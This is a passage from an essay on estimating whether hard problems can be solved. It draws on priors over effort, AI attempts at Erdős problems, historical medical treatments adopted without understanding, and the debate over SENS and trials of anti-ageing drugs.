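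chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Each doubling of the total effort is then equally likely to succeed, whether from 2 person-years to 4 or from 2,000 to 4,000.

Cotton-Barratt mentions that some problems will turn out to be impossible, but leaves this out of his model. To include it, suppose someone puts half of their probability on "impossible" and spreads the other half evenly over four tenfold ranges of effort needed, from 1 to 10,000 person-years, so that each range gets 12.5%. Ten person-years without success rule out the first range, leaving 87.5%, so the probability of "impossible" rises to 50/87.5, or about 57%. After 1,000 person-years without success, it is 50/62.5, or 80%.

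| Fruitless person-years so far | Probability that the problem is impossible | Chance of success before the total is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 57% | 14% |
| 100 | 67% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% |

Both columns go up. Each tenfold increase in effort looks more likely to solve the problem than the last because less of the range is left, but it also takes ten times as much work. After 10 person-years, one more person-year has about a 1 in 170 chance of solving the problem. After 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 11,500.

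These figures depend on the maximum difficulty the range allows. If it runs to 100 million person-years instead of 10,000, then after 1,000 person-years without a solution, the probability that the problem is impossible is only 62%, but the chance of a solution before 10,000 person-years falls from 20% to 8%. Someone who allows for much greater difficulty is therefore more confident that the problem is solvable but less confident that anyone will solve it.

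The table also assumes that nobody could have discovered a barrier, so *q* is zero throughout. If researchers were as likely to have found a barrier as a solution after 1,000 person-years, the probability of "impossible" would still be 50%.

Past failures are some evidence here because whether the problem can be solved is already settled, and we just don't know the answer. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two city council votes, both with even odds. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already decided but hasn't told anyone. If ten research projects each had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But if the problem is like the mayor's vote, with a 50% chance that the answer is no, even a thousand projects can't raise the chance of success above 50%.

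A single best guess of a problem's difficulty leaves out much of this. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* contrasts giving cash to poor people, where every 1% of progress is worth about the same, with laying a railway, which is worth little until somebody finishes it. In the worked case, the middle estimate for a solvable problem is 100 person-years. A funder who treated that estimate as certain would think 10 person-years a waste, though they have about a one in eight chance of being enough.

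The scale-free prior is only meant for people who know almost nothing else about how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt points out that nobody expects another $100 to finish fusion power today, because we can see that the solution isn't that close. If there is a known slow method, the difficulty can't exceed the effort that method would take. If part of the job is routine work that will take 1,000 person-years, the range of possible difficulties has to start at 1,000 person-years.

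### How long problems stay open

The history of other problems would give a better estimate of *r*. AI Impacts collected mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were posed and resolved. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that their survival fits a half-life of 117 years, or roughly a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year. At that rate, about 6% are resolved within ten years and about 28% within 55 years, which is about how long P versus NP has been open.

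So for a well-known conjecture, several decades of failure is normal, and *r* is low. The yearly chance of a solution also doesn't seem to fall as a conjecture ages, though under a scale-free prior each further year of work should be less likely to succeed than the last. Both can be true if the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, as it seems to have done, because total effort then doubles about as often in one century as in the next.

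Bergal lists several reasons to be careful with the data. People may remember old conjectures better if somebody solved them, while especially hard ones may become famous for being hard. There is also little data on conjectures that stayed open for a very long time. The list ends in 2020, before AI systems could contribute much. Three days before the proofs on Valiant's question came out, an Anthropic mathematician announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. If that proof holds up and others follow, the half-life will be much shorter from now on.

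Some people who compare charitable causes make a separate argument that most problems worth considering lie within a 100-fold range of tractability. They define tractability as the share of a problem one would expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. Suppose a typical figure is 10%. A problem ten times as tractable would be more or less solved after one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance of being solved. They think most solvable problems, even very hard ones, are more tractable than that.

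They make exceptions for problems that may be impossible and for those, such as teleportation, that nobody has a plan for solving. These are exactly the cases in dispute, so the argument can't settle whether a problem is solvable, but it helps show how much the doubt should matter. Someone who is 80% sure that a problem is impossible should cut its expected return by a factor of five. To cut it by a factor of 1,000 for this reason alone, they would have to be 99.9% sure.

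Critics have pointed out that doubling a tiny budget can achieve nothing. For example, spending $2 million instead of $1 million would not have vaccinated billions of people against COVID-19. A problem may also be neglected because people have noticed it is intractable. One critic guesses that attempts to influence the very long-term future of human culture vary in tractability by a factor of a million or more.

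### The Erdős problems

Most records of success in mathematics leave out the failures. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that people announce AI systems' successes on open problems but not their failures. One project tried to count both, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reported in January that the success rate was 1% to 2%, with most successes on easier problems. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus tried 353 statements and resolved nine, as The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* reported.

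These problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting of the 652 still open in August 2026. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported on five AI models' attempts to solve them. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

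Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, then ran more attempts. After more than $220,000 of attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, Astra had solved five problems. Some of these solutions took luck. Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three tries each, and with a one in three chance per try, it would fail all three about 30% of the time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 problems produced nothing.

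Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. So within two months, somebody had solved 12 of the 63 problems that Astra had failed to solve. The 172 failures were evidence about what that model could do on that budget, but weak evidence about what a stronger effort would do. It is hard to tell how much stronger the later effort was, because AI companies have generally disclosed little about how many problems they try and what they spend.

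One of the five that Astra solved dates from 1931. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the property that no two different selections from them have the same sum. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any set of *n* numbers with this property, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra found that there is no such limit. If the set is big enough, the fraction can be as small as you like, though the proof doesn't show how big the set must be. Erdős had conjectured that a barrier existed, and for 95 years nobody had been able to prove or disprove it.

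### Why mathematics is a poor sample

Values of *r* or *s* taken from figures like these are hard to apply to a practical problem, mainly because a disproof counts as a solution in mathematics. A proof that a disease can't be treated would not help a patient who wants a treatment. Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs, and Bergal's half-life includes disproved conjectures along with proved ones. Nearly every conjecture is solvable in this sense, apart from the few that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove.

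A better comparison is with problems that require producing a particular object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that may not exist. Another Epoch AI benchmark consists of 50 such problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10% to 40% of them are unsolvable. That would put *s* between 0.6 and 0.9. But this estimate is a guess, and it covers problems that working mathematicians thought were promising enough to submit.

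The Erdős problems are an unusual sample, even within mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that AI's greatest successes in mathematics have come from them, and that mathematicians are studying what makes them unusual. Bloom says that many of the ones AI solved earlier were obscure and were solved with small changes to well-known techniques. He chose the 68 problems to avoid this, but he admits that he also favoured his own interests, and seven of the 68 concern a single type of set.

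An AI system can also make 172 failed attempts at a proof without hurting anyone, and a computer will reject them all. Very few practical problems allow that many tries, and when the tests are poor, some failures will look like successes.

On the other hand, practical problems often have an easier version that is good enough. There may be no efficient method for finding the shortest route through any list of towns, but a delivery company that will accept a route 1% longer can usually get one today. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that advances in AI and computing are already bringing most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while encryption stays secure. Conversely, Axios points out that a proof that P equals NP might not supply a method fast enough to use.

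## Medicine and ageing: did treatment wait for understanding?

For practical problems, medicine is a better guide than mathematics. Doctors have adopted many treatments before anyone could explain them. They have also adopted treatments because the explanation was convincing, and some of those killed people.

### Ether, lithium and lemons

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether vapour to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital, and a surgeon then operated on a growth in the patient's neck. The patient lay still. Everybody in the room knew how patients normally reacted to surgery, so nobody needed a control group to tell that the ether worked. By the end of the year, surgeons in London were using ether too.

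Even a check this easy can mislead. In January 1845, another dentist, Horace Wells, had demonstrated laughing gas in the same city. His patient cried out, the audience jeered, and most doctors lost interest. But laughing gas does relieve pain, and dentists took it up again in the 1860s.

When doctors began using ether as an anaesthetic, nobody knew why it worked. Around 1900, two researchers found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose needed. Most scientists therefore believed for decades that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also block a firefly protein in a test tube without fat. Most researchers now think the drugs act on proteins in nerve cells, but they still disagree about how this makes people unconscious.

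This ignorance didn't delay anaesthesia but made it more dangerous. In 1848, 15-year-old Hannah Greener breathed chloroform, a newer anaesthetic, so that a doctor could remove her toenail, and died within minutes. Doctors argued for about sixty years over whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart, so they didn't know which to watch.

Lithium treatment came from a wrong theory. In the 1940s, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, the extreme excitement seen in what is now called bipolar disorder. He injected guinea pigs with patients' urine, and later with lithium urate, which he chose because it dissolves well. The lithium seemed to calm the animals. Cade took some lithium himself, gave it to ten manic patients, and reported in 1949 that all ten had improved. Nobody ever found the poison, and the guinea pigs may have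 been ill from too much lithium. Researchers still don't agree on how lithium works.

Mania comes and goes by itself, so ten recoveries were weaker evidence for lithium than one patient lying quietly through surgery was for anaesthesia. In 1968, two British psychiatrists were still asking whether lithium's ability to prevent relapses was a myth. Testing it required a comparison group, but not a theory of how lithium worked. A Danish team then took 84 patients who were doing well on lithium and switched 39 of them to a placebo, without telling any of the patients who had been switched. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 who stayed on lithium.

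Scurvy shows what can happen to a cure that nobody understands. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sick sailors into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered quickly, and one was fit for duty in six days. This is modest evidence by itself, because if two of the 12 had been about to recover anyway, there was a 1 in 11 chance that they would be in the same pair. Lind wasn't sure how to interpret the result, and recommended a boiled-down citrus syrup that we now know had lost most of its vitamin C. The Royal Navy only began to issue lemon juice to all its ships in 1795. Its hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 sailors with scurvy in 1780 and two in 1806.

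Many doctors thought lemons worked against scurvy because they were acidic. In the 1860s, the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are more acidic and came from British colonies. But fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice at preventing scurvy, and the navy's bottled juice was hardly effective at all. Nobody noticed at first, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop.

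When scurvy returned on polar expeditions, some doctors stopped believing in citrus and blamed poisons in badly tinned meat. This theory seemed to be confirmed when sick explorers recovered after eating fresh seal. But a missing nutrient would also explain their recovery, and the actual cause was a lack of vitamin C, which was not isolated and identified until around 1930.

Lind's trial had already counted against the acid theory, because the sailors who took vinegar or dilute sulphuric acid barely improved. The navy would have been safer with no theory and a rule against changing the fruit.

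### Handwashing in Vienna

Ignaz Semmelweis worked in the 1840s at Vienna's general hospital, which had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students ran one, and midwives ran the other. Women were far more likely to die of childbed fever in the doctors' clinic. In 1847, a colleague died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same signs of disease as the women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the dissecting room to the delivery room. In May, he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. These are the deaths he later published:

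| | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

The death rate in the doctors' clinic fell almost eightfold. That is slightly below the tenfold threshold Glasziou and colleagues proposed for accepting a result without a randomised trial, but Semmelweis also had a comparison group. The clinics admitted women on alternating days, so the two groups were probably similar.

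Many doctors still rejected his conclusion. They attributed the disease to bad air, or to many causes that differed from patient to patient. The Danish obstetrician Carl Levy thought it improbable that enough matter to kill a woman could remain around a student's fingernails. His objection would have been sensible if the matter were a poison, but bacteria multiply, and few doctors in 1848 had any reason to think of them.

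Semmelweis also made his theory easy to dismiss. He published no full account until 1861, so most doctors first heard about it from his friends. Many understood him to mean that only corpses could cause the fever, but it also occurred in hospitals that did no autopsies. By late 1847 he had found another source. Doctors had examined a woman with a discharging cancer before moving on to other patients, and 11 of 12 women in the same row of beds died. Death rates had also been about as low in the hospital's early decades, so a sceptic could say that they rose and fell for unknown reasons. Semmelweis replied that the hospital's doctors had rarely dissected corpses then.

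His colleagues had asked a reasonable question but drawn a bad conclusion, since they could have doubted the particles and still washed their hands. Chlorine was cheap, and at 3,500 births a year, lowering the death rate from 9.9% to 1.3% would save about 300 lives annually.

### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat

In the 1980s, doctors had a plausible mechanism for preventing sudden death after a heart attack. Survivors who had many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Many doctors prescribed the drugs for this reason, and some thought giving patients a placebo instead would be unethical.

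The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea. Its researchers first gave each patient the drugs openly and kept only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. This favoured the drugs, because it excluded people in whom they visibly failed. The researchers then randomly assigned 755 of the remaining patients to keep taking encainide or flecainide, and 743 to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). In a later part of the trial, 17 of 665 patients on a third drug, moricizine, died or had a cardiac arrest within two weeks, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

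A doctor who treated 20 such patients could see the heart traces improve in all 20, but would have caused about one extra death, which would not have been surprising in a patient with heart disease. The drugs also slow electrical signals through the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle.

The trial discredited extra heartbeats as a surrogate endpoint. It isn't enough for a surrogate to predict death. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, which is roughly

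P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

Once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they had should not improve your estimate of their risk of dying. Extra heartbeats fail this condition badly, since patients on the drugs had few of them but died more often. A drug can meet the condition only if all its effects on survival show up in the surrogate, and researchers can rarely know that about a new drug.

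### How much mechanism does a claim need?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025) explain in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* that evidence of correlation usually comes from randomised trials and studies that follow groups of people, while evidence of mechanism comes from sources such as autopsies, laboratory experiments and medical imaging. Each kind of evidence can correct the other, since a correlation may have a hidden common cause, and a real mechanism may have little effect because something else in the body cancels it out.

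Russo and Williamson's defenders usually take their thesis to mean that doctors need good reason to believe that *some* mechanism explains a treatment's effect. If it meant that doctors must know *how* the treatment works, ether would refute it. Ether easily meets the weaker requirement, because nothing but a mechanism could explain why a patient sleeps through surgery. But a well-run randomised trial also gives good reason to believe that a mechanism exists, so the weaker thesis requires little more than a good trial.

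The arrhythmia drugs don't refute the thesis in either form. Doctors had a mechanism but no evidence that the drugs prolonged life, so Russo and Williamson would also have called that claim unproven. Semmelweis's case is harder for them to explain. They cite it because the medical profession accepted his findings only after germ theory supplied a mechanism. This is a fair description of what happened but a poor model for what doctors should do, because they should wash their hands even before anyone finds the bacteria.

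Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, gives mechanisms a smaller role, because he thinks good comparative studies can show that a treatment works even if nobody can explain it. In a 2011 paper, he defends reasoning from mechanisms only if it meets two conditions. The chain from the treatment to the outcome that patients care about must have no gaps, and the reasoner must allow for the body's complexity, including the chance that the treatment has an opposite effect by another route. The case for the arrhythmia drugs met neither condition. Nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats prevents death, and few doctors took seriously enough the possibility that the drugs could cause death.

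Howick's view fits ether, lithium and the arrhythmia drugs, and it would have supported Semmelweis. Scurvy is the hardest case for it. Good evidence that lemons work doesn't show whether limes will, and doctors can't run a new trial whenever a supplier changes. They have to judge which changes matter, which requires knowing what in the lemon works against scurvy. Howick could reply, correctly, that a wrong theory is worse than none and that the navy should have tested the limes. But only someone with an idea of the mechanism would have known to test the effects of copper pipes and months in storage too.

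Doctors can do without an explanation of why a treatment works when they give it to the same kind of patient as before and can see the outcome that matters. They have more need of an explanation when they change the treatment, treat a different kind of patient, or have to rely on an indirect measurement. Research on ageing usually involves all three.

### Repairing damage without explaining it

Aubrey de Grey, who trained as a computer scientist, thinks medicine could defeat ageing without understanding it very well. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), treats the body like a car that can run indefinitely if somebody keeps replacing the worn parts. De Grey and his colleagues first listed nine kinds of damage, including the loss of cells and the build-up of senescent cells, which no longer divide but harm the tissue around them. He later reduced the list to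 seven. Doctors would periodically repair each kind of damage without needing to know how the body's chemistry produces it.

In *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, published in *EMBO Reports*, 28 researchers attacked the plan (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005). They objected that none of its treatments had ever been shown to lengthen any organism's life, and accused de Grey of presenting ideas without evidence as though they were science. They also raised the side effects of one of his most drastic proposals, which was to prevent cancer by deleting the gene for telomerase throughout the body. Telomerase is an enzyme that lets cells keep dividing.

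In *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, de Grey (2005) answered that he had always addressed those side effects, and that the critics misunderstood engineering. He wouldn't expect one repair to do much by itself, and compared the repairs to the parts of one of Henry Ford's cars, which don't move if you pour burning petrol on them one at a time.

A simple model supports him. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so a treatment that lowers the risk at every age adds roughly

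years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(old risk ÷ new risk)

Suppose seven kinds of damage contribute equally to the risk. Repairing one of them would add less than two years, while repairing six would add about 22. A researcher who tested the repairs separately could easily miss their combined effect.

But this reply makes the plan harder to check. Ford could test a carburettor on a bench because he knew what a working engine needed from it. If a single repair isn't expected to lengthen life, a researcher can measure only whether it reduced the damage, which is a surrogate endpoint like the extra heartbeats. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González report that SENS relies mainly on correlations between treatments and reduced damage. They contrast it with "The Hallmarks of Aging", which gives a more widely accepted list of processes and also calls for evidence of mechanism, partly because such evidence can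 reveal side effects. To get on that list, a process must appear in normal ageing, speed up ageing when researchers make it worse, and slow ageing when they reduce it.

The reply also conflicts with another of de Grey's hopes, "longevity escape velocity", in which early treatments keep people alive until better ones arrive. Weinstein argues in *Stop Making SENS* that evolution tends to make the body's parts fail at about the same time, so curing one cause of failure would extend life very little. If single repairs do little, most of them would have to arrive together for de Grey's plan to work.

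The evidence has since moved somewhat in his favour. Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed research on ageing, cites an experiment that tested one repair from the original list by itself. Mice lived about 25% longer after researchers removed some of their senescent cells.

### The $20,000 challenge

In July 2005, the magazine Technology Review tried to settle the dispute by offering $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate", according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. De Grey's foundation put up half the money. Three of the five entries met the rules. The judges included Craig Venter, who had helped to sequence the human genome, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

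In July 2006, the judges decided that nobody had won. The blog post *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream* (crabsallover, 2010) reprints their reasons. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote for the panel that SENS was a collection of mostly untested hypotheses, which people were free to find intriguing or to doubt. He would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims turned out to be right. Brooks thought the best entry, by Preston Estep and colleagues, criticised SENS without understanding how engineers work. The magazine still paid Estep's team $10,000 for careful scholarship, and the team gave the money to the American Federation for Aging Research, which is now trying to raise money for the metformin trial.

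In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), Estep and his colleagues rejected the verdict and complained that none of the judges was an expert on ageing. They argued that SENS had the marks of pseudoscience, but said they hadn't tried to prove it wrong, because this is extremely difficult with an untested plan that mixes real science with speculation. As an example of pseudoscience, they said de Grey had cited a mouse study to show that a certain kind of genetic error accumulates more slowly in old age, when the study's graphs for normal mice showed it rising at every age.

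De Grey read the verdict as a defeat for his harshest critics. According to comments quoted under Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*, he thought the details made the plan feasible, so judges who had studied it only briefly were bound to have doubts. But the judges would probably have reached the same verdict even if SENS were hopeless, because it's hard to disprove a treatment that doesn't exist yet. So the result is very weak evidence that the plan will work, though it does count against the critics' claim that the plan didn't deserve discussion.

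Of the three entries, Weinstein's came closest to proposing a barrier. He thought it highly likely that ageing has no solution, because any intervention big enough to stop it would create worse problems. His main example was the brain, which has a finite capacity to store memories. Evolution had no reason to make that capacity much larger than our longest-lived ancestors needed, so he doubted that a brain could cope with 300 or 500 years of memories. He also expected very old people to develop diseases that nobody has yet lived long enough to get. These are reasonable worries about a 500-year life, but they have little bearing on whether medicine could add 20 healthy years.

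Fight Aging!, which supports SENS, points out that people built bridges long before they understood materials. But builders soon learn of their mistakes because a bad bridge usually falls down, whereas a bad treatment for ageing could look fine for decades.

### Checking the chain link by link

*Puzzles, promises and a cure for ageing* (2008), a review in Nature, takes nearly the opposite view to de Grey's. It accepts that drugs, genes and diet can change how long laboratory animals live, but concludes that scientists need to understand the causes of ageing better before they can judge whether abolishing it is realistic.

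John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who tested the air conditioner, proposes a way to get that understanding. In *Project Proposal*, he compares ageing research to hundreds of groups building aeroplane parts without a blueprint. He would take one or a few diseases of old age and map every step from the root cause to the symptoms, in enough detail to calculate whether a treatment would work. At each step he would check whether one thing causes the next, and whether the cause changes enough with age to explain the effect.

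Wentworth likes SENS, but notes that it has no built-in way to detect mistakes. If the list of damage leaves out a root cause, nobody will know until doctors have repaired everything else and patients still get ill. If it includes something harmless, nobody may ever know. With a causal chain, researchers can check each link as they go, often using published data. For example, textbooks commonly say that arteries stiffen partly because they gain collagen relative to elastin, a stretchier protein, but most of the studies Wentworth found that had measured the ratio showed no significant change with age.

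Wentworth's own checks can go wrong too. He argues that senescent cells can't be a root cause of ageing because the body replaces them within days or weeks. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the body makes *p* new senescent cells a day and clears a fraction *r* of them each day, their number settles at about *p*/*r*, which can rise with age because *p* rises or because *r* falls. The cells are short-lived in both cases. If *r* falls, a drug that removes the cells can make up for the lost clearance and keep their number low indefinitely. If *p* keeps rising, something else is causing the increase, and people will need more and more of the drug. The commenter agreed with Wentworth's conclusion only because a study had found that *p* rises.

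Wentworth also criticises the many attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease by clearing deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain, because he says the deposits are broken down and replaced within hours. Dissolved amyloid is, but the plaques last much longer. In a trial of 1,795 people published after his proposal, the drug lecanemab cleared plaques and slowed mental decline by 27% over 18 months. Doctors dispute whether patients would notice a benefit this small, so amyloid is probably one of several causes.

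These errors matter because a chain is correct only if every link is. If each of eight links has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 66% chance. Even a correct chain doesn't supply a treatment. By 1956, scientists had traced sickle-cell disease to a single wrong building block in one protein, which is about as complete an explanation as medicine gets. But doctors had no tool to correct it until the 1980s, when a bone-marrow transplant for leukaemia also cured a girl's sickle-cell disease. Most patients have no well-matched donor, and regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment only in 2023.

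Open Philanthropy's reviewers would therefore put much of the money into tools. They think a funder trying to understand ageing 30 years earlier would have done best to support basic work on gene sequencing, microscopy and cell biology, most of which nobody would have called research on ageing. They think removing senescent cells, or something similar, might add several years of healthy life within 10 to 20 years, but that larger gains would take decades. One of them, Nick Beckstead, gave at least a 93% probability that by 2067 no set of medical treatments would have been shown to add 25 years to the lives of healthy adults. He would withdraw the forecast if something like advanced AI greatly sped up science.

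Huber Warner, the lead author of the EMBO Reports article, later concluded in a separate critique that SENS was too unlikely to succeed to be worth pursuing. De Grey replied in *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006) that this conclusion rests on factual and logical errors. Beckstead's forecast leaves open whether SENS is worth pursuing, because it allows up to a 7% chance of a very large benefit, which might be enough to justify trying.

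### How long it takes to see a longer life

Statisticians can estimate how many deaths a trial needs before it can show that a drug lengthens life. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with two equal groups, the number is about

deaths needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. The gains in this table use the eight-year doubling again:

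| Cut in death rate | Approximate gain in life | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 years | 65 |
| 20% | 2.6 years | 630 |
| 10% | 1.2 years | 2,800 |

Among 3,000 people around 70 years old, about 60 might die in a year. If a drug immediately halved the death rate, a trial of that size would detect the effect within about two years. To detect a 10% cut, researchers would have to wait until nearly everyone in the trial had died. The planned metformin trial might have 400 deaths in six years, too few to reliably detect even a 20% cut. This is one reason its designers also want to count new cases of diseases such as cancer and dementia.

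The benefit of a drug that slows ageing would be even harder to detect, because it would build up gradually. If the drug made the risk of death double every nine years instead of every eight, then after five years the death rate among people taking it would be only 5% lower than among people not taking it.

Mice live two or three years, so researchers can test drugs on them quickly, but many drugs that work in mice fail in people. For human trials, researchers want a biomarker, a measurement in the body that changes early and predicts what will happen later. Blood pressure is a good biomarker for strokes, because many trials of quite different drugs have found that lowering it prevents strokes. But a biomarker that works for one kind of drug may fail for another. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72% in a trial of about 15,000 people, but 93 people taking it died, compared with 59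 on the comparison treatment.

No ageing clock has a record like that of blood pressure, and the clocks give conflicting results. In a two-year American trial called CALERIE, 220 healthy adults were randomly assigned to eat less or to eat as usual. On one clock, those who ate less aged 2% to 3% more slowly, but two others showed no significant change. To find out which clock to trust, researchers have to follow people in several such trials until they fall ill or die. Measures of how well people function, such as walking speed and grip strength, have the advantage that patients value them for their own sake, so an improvement would be worth something even if it didn't predict a longer life.

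By late 2026, no trial had shown that a drug slows ageing in people. The metformin trial still hadn't started, and rentosertib's effect on ageing clocks had been measured in a few dozen patients with lung disease. A year-long trial of low doses of rapamycin, which lengthens the lives of mice, found no significant effect on its main measure, the fat around the organs. In 2020, a drug meant to clear senescent cells from arthritic knees did no better than a placebo, although the approach had worked in mice. None of the completed trials was large or long enough to measure survival.

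The best human evidence that a new drug can lengthen lives comes from a trial that wasn't about ageing. In it, 17,604 overweight people with heart disease received either the weight-loss drug semaglutide or a placebo. Over a little more than three years, 4.3% of those on the drug died, compared with 5.2% of those on the placebo, a reduction of about a fifth. There were 833 deaths in the trial, slightly more than the formula requires for an effect of that size. Nobody knows whether semaglutide slowed ageing or just protected damaged hearts. The answer doesn't change the benefit to patients like those in the trial, but it matters to a healthy 50-year-old who is thinking of taking the drug, because it would probably do much for them only if it slows ageing.
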